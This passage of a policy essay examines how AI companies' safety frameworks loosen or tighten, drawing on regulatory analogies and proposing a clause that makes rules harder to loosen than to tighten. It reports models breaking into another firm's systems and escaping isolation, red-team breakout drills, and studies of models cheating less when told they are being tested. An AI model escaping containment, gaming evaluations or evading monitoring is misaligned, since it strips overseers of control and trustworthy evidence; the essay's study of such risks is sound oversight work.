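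OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. This was a near miss, and OpenAI, unlike NASA's managers with the O-rings, treated the failed assumption as a reason to stop. But its models had broken into another firm's systems two months earlier, so it could hardly have ignored the warning.

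On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It conceded that these documents wouldn't yet be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power. In October, OpenAI said it would cut off frontier models from the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

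On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought the new practices together. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on models to behave well. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolation, so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a direct response to the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September.

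### No new framework so far

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's list of safety posts, *Safety*, has no entries from 7 October to 9 November, although the company did update its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

Since July, OpenAI's practice has mostly become stricter under rules written earlier, whereas in northern Iraq practice became looser. A count of revisions to the written rules, like Zhu's, would miss nearly all of the change at OpenAI.

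Rules that exist only in a blog post may also be easier to drop, because California's duty to publish and justify changes applies to frameworks and may not cover them. OpenAI calls its safety-case guidelines "initial" and expects to change them. The British government's AI Security Institute is unlikely to hold the company to them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warned that AI capabilities had outpaced several practices for managing risk, but said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

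### A limit that companies could share

In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would promise not to go past a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures meaning better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

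Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case for shared safety checks on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but they did not specify the limit or how a company would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They also acknowledged that the pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can fall behind. Anthropic had used much the same argument in February to drop its general promise to pause, while OpenAI used it to ask for a rule that would bind everyone.

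Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. That wouldn't be drift if companies first had to show that their safeguards worked. But without an agreed way to show this, a company eager to release its next model could declare that it was confident in its safeguards.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. A limit on loss is also easy to game, and would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. For example, two companies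 could stop at the same perplexity, and one could then spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning and produce a model that is far better at hacking, without exceeding the limit. Fixed computing thresholds have the same weakness. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this because it would combine loss with other measurements.

### A cycle, or a lasting change

The events since July count strongly against the idea that AI companies' safeguards only loosen. They fit a cycle like the one in bank regulation, but they also fit a steady tightening as models become more dangerous. Five months is too short to tell the two apart. The difference would show only after a long period without an escape, when Congress has turned to other issues and a rival has just released a better model.

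OpenAI's next framework will be the earliest test of whether these changes last. The monitoring, the ban on internet access and the safety documents will be harder to abandon quietly if the framework makes them firm commitments. If it makes them optional, much of the tightening will depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. The largest training run is another test, because OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour before going ahead. Outsiders should be able to see that evidence.

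OpenAI will always be tempted to cut monitoring to save money. Reducing the 20% to 5% would be justified if OpenAI had learned from evidence that better detectors caught just as many staged escapes at the lower level, but doing so because a year had passed without an alert would repeat the harbour board's mistake.

Comparing companies would help identify why they tightened their rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in the summer, and those disclosures did not include Google DeepMind. If DeepMind tightens its training and testing rules as much as the others and keeps them just as long, rising capabilities or political pressure would explain the change better than the shock of an incident. If it changes little until one of its own models escapes, the premise that companies tighten rules only after harm will look much stronger.

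## Making a rule harder to loosen than to tighten

OpenAI could undo most of the safeguards it added in 2026 as quickly as it introduced them. An asymmetric rule would make that more difficult, because its revision procedure or standard of evidence makes the rule harder to loosen than to tighten. Governments have used asymmetric rules for decades, on subjects from water pollution to twin-engined airliners. AI companies have so far adopted only parts of such a rule.

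### When the two directions deserve different treatment

Suppose the harbour board isn't sure that a higher wave limit is safe. If it is safe, raising the limit saves an amount B. If it isn't, raising the limit costs an amount H. When the board's confidence that the higher limit is safe is c, raising it pays on average only if

c × B > (1 − c) × H, or c > H/(H + B)

If loosening a limit would save £400,000 and the possible loss is also £400,000, the board needs to be just over 50% confident that the looser limit is safe. If the possible loss is £20 million, it needs to be 98% confident. By the same reasoning, it should lower an existing limit as soon as it sees more than a 2% chance that the limit is unsafe. The board therefore needs far more evidence to loosen a limit than to tighten one.

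Making a rule harder to loosen than to tighten also reduces drift. In the earlier ferry model, a board that reversed nine loosening steps after each incident ended up with a yearly risk of about 10%. If it had loosened after only one quiet year in ten, the risk would have ended up near 1%.

### Approval from another body

One way to make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten is to let the people who run it tighten it themselves but require someone else's consent to loosen it. California's voters created something like this in 1988 with Proposition 103, which required insurers to get the state's approval before raising prices. The legislature can amend the proposition by a two-thirds vote if the amendment furthers the proposition's purposes. Any other amendment needs a new public vote.

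In 1990, legislators exempted companies that sell surety bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will finish a job. The California Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1995 because it didn't further the proposition's purposes, and a state appeals court blocked another amendment in 2005. The safeguard worked because judges, who had no part in writing the amendments, decided whether each one furthered those purposes.

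A second approval is a much weaker safeguard if the second body depends on the first for its information. NASA's senior reviewers could stop a launch, but they saw only the summaries that project teams gave them.

### A wait before the change takes effect

Gambling sites licensed in Britain must lower a customer's deposit limit as soon as the customer asks. If the customer asks for a higher limit, the site must wait 24 hours and then get the customer to confirm the request. The delay gives people time to reconsider a decision they made during a losing streak.

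The Paris climate agreement has a much longer delay. A country cannot give notice to leave until three years after it joins, and the notice takes effect a year later. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back within 30 days.

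The delay therefore kept the United States in the agreement for almost all of one presidential term. But the Trump administration could roll back climate rules at home without waiting, so practice loosened while the country was still formally committed. A delay also achieves little unless someone can use the time to find a mistake, object or replace the people who made the decision. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, only the one-year wait still applied, and he was still president when it ended.

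### Proof from whoever wants the change

From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. Engines then became far more reliable. The Federal Aviation Administration began to allow flights up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and up to 180 in 1988. Airlines and manufacturers had to qualify for each extension, partly by showing that the type of engine shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours for the 120-minute limit and once in 50,000 hours for the 180-minute limit.

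This burden of proof was heavy but possible to meet. By the rule of three, 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown would show with 95% confidence that the shutdown rate was below one per 50,000 engine hours. A hundred twin-engined aircraft flying ten hours a day would log that many in 75 days. The harbour board, with records from only one ferry, would need centuries to show anything comparable about sinkings.

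The regulator relaxed a strict rule in stages, and twin-engined aircraft now fly most long routes safely. But the evidence a regulator asks for covers only the risks it asks about. In 2001, an Air Transat Airbus on one of these extended routes lost all its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores with all 306 people alive. The regulator couldn't have predicted such a leak from statistics on engine failures.

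A burden of proof can also be the same in both directions. In 1981, the American highway safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts before the rule took effect. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency hadn't justified the reversal. Courts demand reasons for new rules too, so this burden protects whatever rule is already in place, strict or loose. The strict rule was worth protecting here, because the agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

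### Laws against backsliding

Legislators can go further and forbid most loosening. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which lasts no more than five years. Suppose an official uses professional judgement to limit a pollutant to 20 milligrams per litre, and the Environmental Protection Agency later issues a national guideline of 30 for that industry. An anti-backsliding provision that Congress added in 1987 normally requires the factory's next permit to keep the limit at 20.

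The provision has exceptions that let officials loosen a limit if they made a technical mistake, if the factory has changed substantially, or if new information would have justified a looser limit originally. A revised regulation doesn't count as new information. Officials can also loosen a limit if the factory installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet the limit. Even under these exceptions, the new limit can't be looser than the current national guideline or let the river fall below its water quality standard.

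A similar law bars the US Energy Department from weakening efficiency standards for appliances. In January 2001, the department raised the minimum efficiency of home air conditioners by 30%. A new administration then cut the increase to 20%. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the cut broke the law, and the 30% increase took effect in 2006.

The main weakness of a bar on loosening rules is that it can discourage people from agreeing to strict ones in the first place. A factory that suspects it could cut a pollutant to 10 milligrams per litre has a reason not to find out, because a stricter limit in one permit is hard to loosen in the next.

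### Permissions that run out

A government can also allow an exception for a fixed period, so that the strict rule returns unless someone justifies the exception again. Rich countries agreed under a treaty to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005. Governments could apply for exemptions for farmers with no workable alternative, but the treaty's members had to agree to the amounts. The American exemption covered about 9,500 tonnes in 2005, or 37% of the country's use in 1991. In 2016, its last year, it covered about 235 tonnes.

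The treaty also exempted the treatment of quarantined goods, with no expiry date or cap. Worldwide use for that purpose has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. This may be because substitutes are harder to find for quarantine, but the comparison suggests that having to reapply kept up the pressure to find substitutes for other uses.

Renewing an exemption can become a formality. The US Transportation Department grants special permits to carry dangerous goods in ways its rules would otherwise forbid. The first permit lasts up to two years and most renewals up to four. In 2009 and 2010, the department's inspector general found that officials had been granting and renewing permits without properly checking the companies' safety records. Expiry dates can also loosen regulation when they apply to the safety rules themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new end dates, for example, remove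 safety rules unless officials act to keep them.

### A buffer that has to fall quickly

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that regulators can require banks to hold during a boom. Regulators can loosen this requirement faster than they can tighten it, the opposite of an asymmetric safety rule. Under the international agreement of 2010, they announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, but they can cut the buffer immediately.

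There are good reasons for this. Banks build capital mainly by keeping profits, which takes time, and a bank that had to meet a higher requirement overnight might stop lending instead. In a crisis, a delay in lowering the requirement would defeat the purpose of the buffer. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £12 billion of capital, and must hold capital equal to 12% of those assets, including a 2% buffer. If it loses £2 billion and the buffer stays in force, its remaining £10 billion supports only about £83 billion of assets, so it has to cut lending sharply or raise new capital. If the regulator removes the buffer, the bank can keep all £100 billion.

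Cutting the buffer loosens the text of the rule, but the capital is meant to be used in a crisis, so cutting the buffer then should not require high-level approval.

The harder problem is getting regulators to build the buffer at all. The agreement gives them a guide based on how far credit, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-term trend. The suggested buffer rises steadily from zero at a gap of 2 percentage points to 2.5% at a gap of 10, but regulators don't have to follow the guide. By the end of 2019, only about 15 countries and territories, nearly all in Europe, had raised the buffer above zero or announced that they would. In March 2019, the Federal Reserve voted to leave the American buffer at zero.

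In Britain, the delay twice kept an announced increase from taking effect. The Bank of England announced a buffer of 0.5% in March 2016 and cancelled it in July, after the vote to leave the European Union. It later raised the buffer to 1% and announced in December 2019 that it would rise to 2% a year later. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the Bank cut the buffer to zero with immediate effect.

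Many regulators have since stopped waiting for clear signs of a boom. Britain restored its buffer to 2% in July 2023 and treats that as the normal level when risks are neither high nor low. The Netherlands, Sweden and Australia also keep a buffer in ordinary times, and by the end of 2025 most countries in the European Economic Area had one. The United States had never used the buffer by then. With a positive normal level, regulators don't have to prove that a boom is dangerous before tightening, and they can still act quickly in a crisis.

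### How AI companies amend their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a single procedure for changing their frameworks, whichever direction the change goes.

| Company | Who proposes a change | Who approves or reviews it | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The new text and a changelog, by the day it takes effect |
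| OpenAI | Any of several safety, security, legal and executive leaders | Legal staff run the process, and two board-level bodies see material changes | Material changes and the reasons for them, within 30 days |
| Google | Not specified | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review it | A version history with a list of the latest changes |

The OpenAI entry comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Legal staff decide which updates the document needs. The board-level bodies receive material updates "for oversight", which does not give them the right to refuse the changes.

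Some of Anthropic's provisions make its rules somewhat harder to loosen than to tighten. It promises to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons "equally or more robust" even if the details change. It also says it will try not to revise its Roadmap goals "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them", and it requires extra approval for Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with rivals. But the board can remove any of these provisions through the ordinary procedure.

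Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest version of Google DeepMind's rules, also lets the company move some limits without revising the document. An alert threshold is an early warning that a model may soon reach a dangerous capability level. If a model sets off the alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, it may change the threshold as part of its response. Google may also adjust alert thresholds when progress is so fast that its safety margin looks too small. Both changes can be sensible, since an early test may turn out to be too easy. But Google can make the first change just after a model has set off the alert, when the pressure to release it is greatest.

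### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to describe in them what would lead to an update. They must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the law doesn't define "material". The bill amending New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses almost identical words. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

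The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding. Companies that sign it must explain changes to their frameworks, keep the frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of every update within five business days. Their yearly assessment must cover whether the framework's rules are adequate and any failures to follow them. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

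The code's rules on when a company must hold an extra assessment also come close to being asymmetric. Its examples of triggers include serious incidents, near misses and safeguards that have become less effective. Problems like these can therefore bring a review forward, but a year without them can't. Once a review begins, however, the company can still loosen its framework, provided that the framework remains state of the art.

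None of these laws or codes sets a higher standard for loosening, and none requires companies to list each change and its direction. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. A company could comply by publishing a marked-up copy of the text, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries didn't properly identify two of them. California's duty to give reasons hasn't obviously helped. Companies failed to properly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

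The laws may also fail to cover important changes because companies have written separate documents to comply with them. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the one California requires, so changing only the Preparedness Framework might not trigger the duty to give reasons. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its main policy. Zhu found that the compliance framework's changelog described four versions, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the texts of the three earlier ones, so nobody outside the company could check the descriptions.

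### A model clause

A company or legislator could combine several of these devices in a short amendment clause:

1. The company publishes the old and new wording of every change and states its direction. Waivers and new interpretations count as changes.
2. A change is a loosening if it would permit anything that the old wording would have stopped. If reviewers can't agree on the direction, they treat it as a loosening.
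3. A tightening takes effect immediately.
4. A loosening takes effect 60 days after publication, and only if an outside body that the company can't dismiss finds that the published evidence supports it. Evidence that a replacement protects people at least as well is enough. A lack of incidents alone is not.
5. A loosening lapses after a year unless the outside body renews it on the basis of new evidence.
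6. The same rules apply to replacing the whole framework and to changing this clause.

Under the clause, Anthropic's 2024 change from testing every three months to testing every six is a loosening, because it permits a delay that the old rule forbade. Anthropic could still have made the change by showing that the new schedule would find dangerous abilities at least as quickly as the old one.

In the earlier example, that was true on average if the quick tests it replaced caught fewer than about 58% of those abilities. Anthropic could have checked this by running its quick tests on models it already knew had a particular ability. If the tests really caught 40% of cases, about 20 independent trials would typically be enough to show with 95% confidence that the true figure was below 58%. If they really caught 50%, it would take about 100 trials. The outside body might have accepted weaker evidence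 if Anthropic had kept a quick check every three months. After a year, Anthropic would have had to show what the longer tests had found or return to the old interval.

The clause wouldn't have excused the tests that were three days late, because even a short waiver needs 60 days' notice. Anthropic would still have had to report a breach, as it did. That result is reasonable because reporting a breach leaves the rule in place.

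**A disputed revision.** DeepMind's 2025 revision of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to classify. It removed the example of a doubling, the reference to the years 2020–2024 and the wording that covered models nobody had yet used to speed up research. Dropping the example might lower the threshold, because a smaller increase could now count, or raise it, because DeepMind could now decide that a doubling isn't enough. Reviewers can get closer to an answer by applying both versions to the same situations.

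| Situation | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| A model could double the 2020–2024 pace, but nobody has used it to do so | Crosses the threshold | Does not cross it |
| A model has already doubled that pace | Crosses it | Depends on which years count as historical |
| A model has raised that pace by half | Unclear | Unclear |

The first situation is enough to decide the question, because the old wording would have covered a model that the new wording leaves out. If DeepMind restored the words about what a model could do, the reviewers might still disagree about the rest of the change, and it would count as a loosening under the clause. DeepMind could then add a sentence saying that a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace always counts. It would lose nothing by doing so if it only meant to make the threshold clearer or stricter.

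The same test can be too harsh on honest clarifications. When readers found two meanings in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, the clause would have pushed the company towards the stricter meaning, even if nobody there had intended that meaning. Mixed changes are also common, and excluding them from Zhu's count reduces the share of changes that loosened commitments from 75% to 70%.

### What asymmetry costs

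Making rules harder to loosen than to tighten can keep bad ones in place. Insurers blame Proposition 103 for holding home insurance prices below the cost of California's growing wildfire risk, and several large ones stopped selling new policies there. Supporters of the law dispute this, but if the insurers are right, a law meant to protect customers made it hard for some of them to find cover. The extra caution in nuclear regulation also did harm when utilities burned coal instead.

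This is a good argument against absolute bars, and against using the same procedure for every rule. For the ferry, a 60-day wait would cost about £66,000 in cancelled sailings if the wave limit turned out to be pointless. That is worth paying when the alternative might be a sinking, but not when the worst outcome is a dented car. Where a mistake would do little damage and be easy to reverse, the formula at the start of the section gives little reason to make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten.

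Companies would almost certainly promise less in some cases if they knew that promises would be hard to withdraw, for the same reason that a factory avoids a strict permit. But a smaller promise can protect people more. Suppose a strict promise gives ten units of protection while it lasts, but a company would drop it in half of the cases where it mattered. It would give five units on average, while a modest promise that always holds might give six. Companies could also label some commitments as trials with an end date, which would let them test a strict safeguard without having to keep it permanently.

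A legal minimum would limit how far companies could lower their promises. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks. The European requirement to stay state of the art is a weaker minimum, because the state of the art could decline if the leading companies all lowered their standards together. Stelling and colleagues raise a related concern about companies that measure their risks against their competitors' risks.

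Another objection is that people who can't change a rule's wording will reinterpret it. Federal law limits American showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In December 2020, the Energy Department redefined "showerhead" so that each nozzle in a multi-nozzle shower counted separately. A shower with three nozzles could then use 7.5 gallons a minute without any change to the limit. The department reversed the change a year later and brought back the looser approach in 2025.

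AI companies have plenty of room to do the same, because so many commitments in their frameworks depend on words such as "significant" or "acceptable". Counting interpretations as changes helps only if outsiders find out about them. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its judgements were right. An effective review would sample actual decisions, including decisions that a model had not crossed a threshold, and check whether the company had applied its terms the same way as the year before.

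Finally, people who can't bend a strict rule may get rid of it. From the 1974 model year, American regulators required that most new cars not start until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the requirement, and in October 1974 Congress abolished it and barred the highway safety agency from bringing it back. A company can also drop a promise that has become too demanding, as Anthropic did when it replaced its pause commitment in version 3.0. Temporary relaxations reduce this risk by letting people deal with an urgent problem without abandoning the rule.

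A company can't rule out complete repeal of its safety rules by adding a clause to them, because the board that adopted the clause can delete it. A law or a contract with an outside body could prevent it. California could start by requiring companies to publish any loosening 30 days before it takes effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Regulators, employees and customers would then have a month to object while the old safeguard was still in force.

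## What to observe when incidents are rare

Requiring whoever wants to loosen a rule to prove that this is safe is fair only if they can get the proof in a reasonable time. The harbour board can't wait 299 years to find out whether its wave limit is right. It can learn sooner from events more common than a capsize, such as lorries breaking loose, or from tests and inspections that don't depend on anything going wrong.

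### Near misses in American aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. The pilots' union told the FAA that an agency that punished pilots could not also receive their reports. NASA took over in April 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds.

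Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA removes their names and destroys the originals. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. Pilots who broke a rule by mistake also escape a fine or suspension if they report it within ten days and the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years. About 42% of reports involve no violation, so immunity isn't the only reason people report.

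NASA's analysts read each report and warn whoever can fix the hazard, though NASA can't order them to fix it. The analysts had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. After pilots complained that mirrors at a Californian solar plant were dazzling them, the plant changed the mirrors' positions. AOPA also credits the reporting system with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight, and with clearer wording for the kind of instruction that misled the TWA crew.

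The number of reports sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a poor guide to how dangerous flying is. Flying did not become 22 times as dangerous when reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The total depends on how many people fly, how many of them know about the system and what they gain by reporting. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a valid statistical sample, and adds that airlines' own reporting schemes may change what crews send to NASA. The public database is even more selective, because analysts choose only about 7% of reports for it.

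To get a rate, the harbour board would need to record every near miss and divide the total by the number of crossings. A sensor on the car deck could record near misses without relying on the captain. The board would still need written reports to learn why the lorries came loose. It should treat near misses as warnings, because in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people who treated them as successes took more risks.

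### How a frequent signal saves time

Suppose that, on ferries like this one, lorries break loose 100 times for every capsize. The board wants to show that the risk of a capsize is below 1% a year. If the ratio holds, it only has to show that lorries break loose less than once a year on average. By the rule of three, three years without a loose lorry would be enough for 95% confidence, compared with about 300 years without a capsize. If one lorry broke loose, the board would need just under five years of records in total, with no others.

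This works only if the ratio is stable. Suppose the true risk of a capsize is 1% a year, and most capsizes start with water entering the hull. The company buys stronger straps, which cut the number of loose lorries by 90% but hardly affect the risk of a capsize. The ratio of loose lorries to capsizes falls from 100 to 1 to about 10 to 1. A board that still assumes 100 to 1 will estimate the risk of a capsize at 0.1%, a tenth of its true level.

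Loosening the rule can also change the ratio of loose lorries to capsizes, because a loose lorry is more likely to tip the ship over in 2.5-metre waves than in 2-metre ones. The board therefore needs to know how a near miss leads to a disaster. If one loose lorry in ten makes the ship list badly, and one bad list in ten ends in a capsize, the ratio is 100 to 1. Engineers can use a wave tank to check how much more often a bad list ends in a capsize in higher waves, without waiting for a real one.

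### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made ratios of minor to serious accidents famous in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He wrote that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a serious injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

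Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, has objected that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original records are no longer available. The ratio also varies by hazard, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill someone than a slip in a corridor. Most importantly, small and large accidents often have different causes. A refinery that repairs its stairs will have fewer injuries but the same risk of an explosion.

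In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had relied on injury rates, which mostly reflected everyday accidents, to judge how well it was preventing major ones. Earlier vapour releases were a better signal. The vent stack involved in the explosion had released flammable vapour eight times in the previous decade or so.

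Heinrich's wording was more careful than many later uses of the triangle, because he referred to similar accidents. Earlier vapour releases at Texas City, unlike twisted ankles, were useful warnings because they were an early stage of the same kind of disaster.

### Signals that need no harm at all

A stress test examines how something would cope with rare conditions. The harbour board does this with a wave tank, and the Federal Reserve does it by testing banks against imaginary recessions. The results arrive in weeks, but they cover only the conditions the testers chose. The Fed's scenarios did not include the rising interest rates that hurt Silicon Valley Bank. British regulators also require reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. Such a test might have drawn attention to interest rates.

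An independent audit can check whether people follow the rule, but not whether 2 metres is the right limit. If an auditor picks 60 sailings at random and finds that the harbour master read the wave buoy before all of them, the board can be 95% confident that he skips it less than 5% of the time. Such an audit would have revealed the gap between orders and practice in northern Iraq before anyone died.

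A capability threshold shows whether the hazard itself has grown. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of what the model could do in tests, before it had harmed anyone. Capability thresholds are the most useful of these signals for AI, where the hazard can change several times a year, but they depend on tests with clear results.

### When tests can't settle the question

Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biological weapons tests that staff can run quickly. These tests no longer show clearly whether the risk is low or high, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to someone in a laboratory.

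An easy test stops being useful once all models pass it, and the company then needs a harder one. Suppose 95% of dangerous models pass a test, and so do 80% of harmless ones. If a company starts out 50% sure that its model is dangerous, a fail lowers that to 20%, but a pass raises it only to 54%.

Harder tests take time, and laboratory trials like the one Anthropic supported take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Outside testers also struggle to keep up with new models. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

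In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may get stuck with rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

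If anyone who wants to loosen a rule has to prove that loosening it is safe, an unclear result leaves the existing safeguards in place. Deciding whether to add expensive new ones after an unclear result is harder. A company could settle this in advance by agreeing that a model that passes all the quick tests gets the stronger safeguards until a harder test clears it.

### Models that suspect a test

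Tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would in real use, so the 96% doesn't show that the test failed. But other evidence suggests that suspicion can affect behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlights that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse,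 or by how much.

One small experiment directly measured how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. But if the result holds more widely, a reviewer who saw only the runs labelled as a benchmark would underestimate cheating in ordinary use by a factor of about five.

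More realistic tests can help. AISI built one that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models suspected they were being tested much less often there than in a standard testing tool. Companies can also monitor models in real use, although AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Testers could routinely repeat peralice's comparison. If a model behaves much better when told it is being tested, its good results in other tests deserve less trust.

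### Loosening for a limited group first

A board that can't settle the question with tests can try the looser rule on a small scale. Suppose the harbour authority oversees twenty similar ferries instead of one. It picks ten by lot to sail in waves of up to 2.5 metres and keeps the other ten at 2 metres. Without the second group for comparison, the board couldn't tell whether a rise in near misses came from the new limit or from a stormy year.

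The board also has to decide beforehand what result would end the trial. Suppose each group would normally have about ten loose lorries over a fixed number of crossings. The board could restore the old limit if the ferries with the looser limit had at least eight more loose lorries than the others. If the new limit made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. But if the new limit doubled the number of loose lorries, the board would detect the increase only about two-thirds of the time.

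With a trigger of four, the board would catch a doubling 88% of the time and wrongly end a harmless trial 22% of the time. A trigger of four is the better choice when a mistake could sink a ship. If the trial were four times as long and the trigger were 15, the board would catch a doubling about 99% of the time and wrongly end a harmless trial only 5% of the time.

If the board chose the trigger afterwards, the company could explain away each loose lorry, as NASA's managers did with damaged O-rings. The trial also has to finish before the looser limit applies to everyone. Several confirmatory trials of drugs given accelerated approval had trouble enrolling patients because people could already get the drug without joining.

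Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models describes two versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. A year without misuse by vetted users wouldn't show that the public could safely have the looser version, because the company chose those users for being trustworthy. A fairer trial would relax one filter for a random half of a group of similar customers and compare how often people in each half tried to misuse the model and how often they succeeded.

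The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, and less on tests before release. This approach suits harms that stay within the trial and stop when it ends, but not a filter against biological weapons, because a single user in the trial group could start an epidemic. It also doesn't suit publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

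### What three states require

American states have begun to require AI companies to report incidents, and Illinois will also require audits.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
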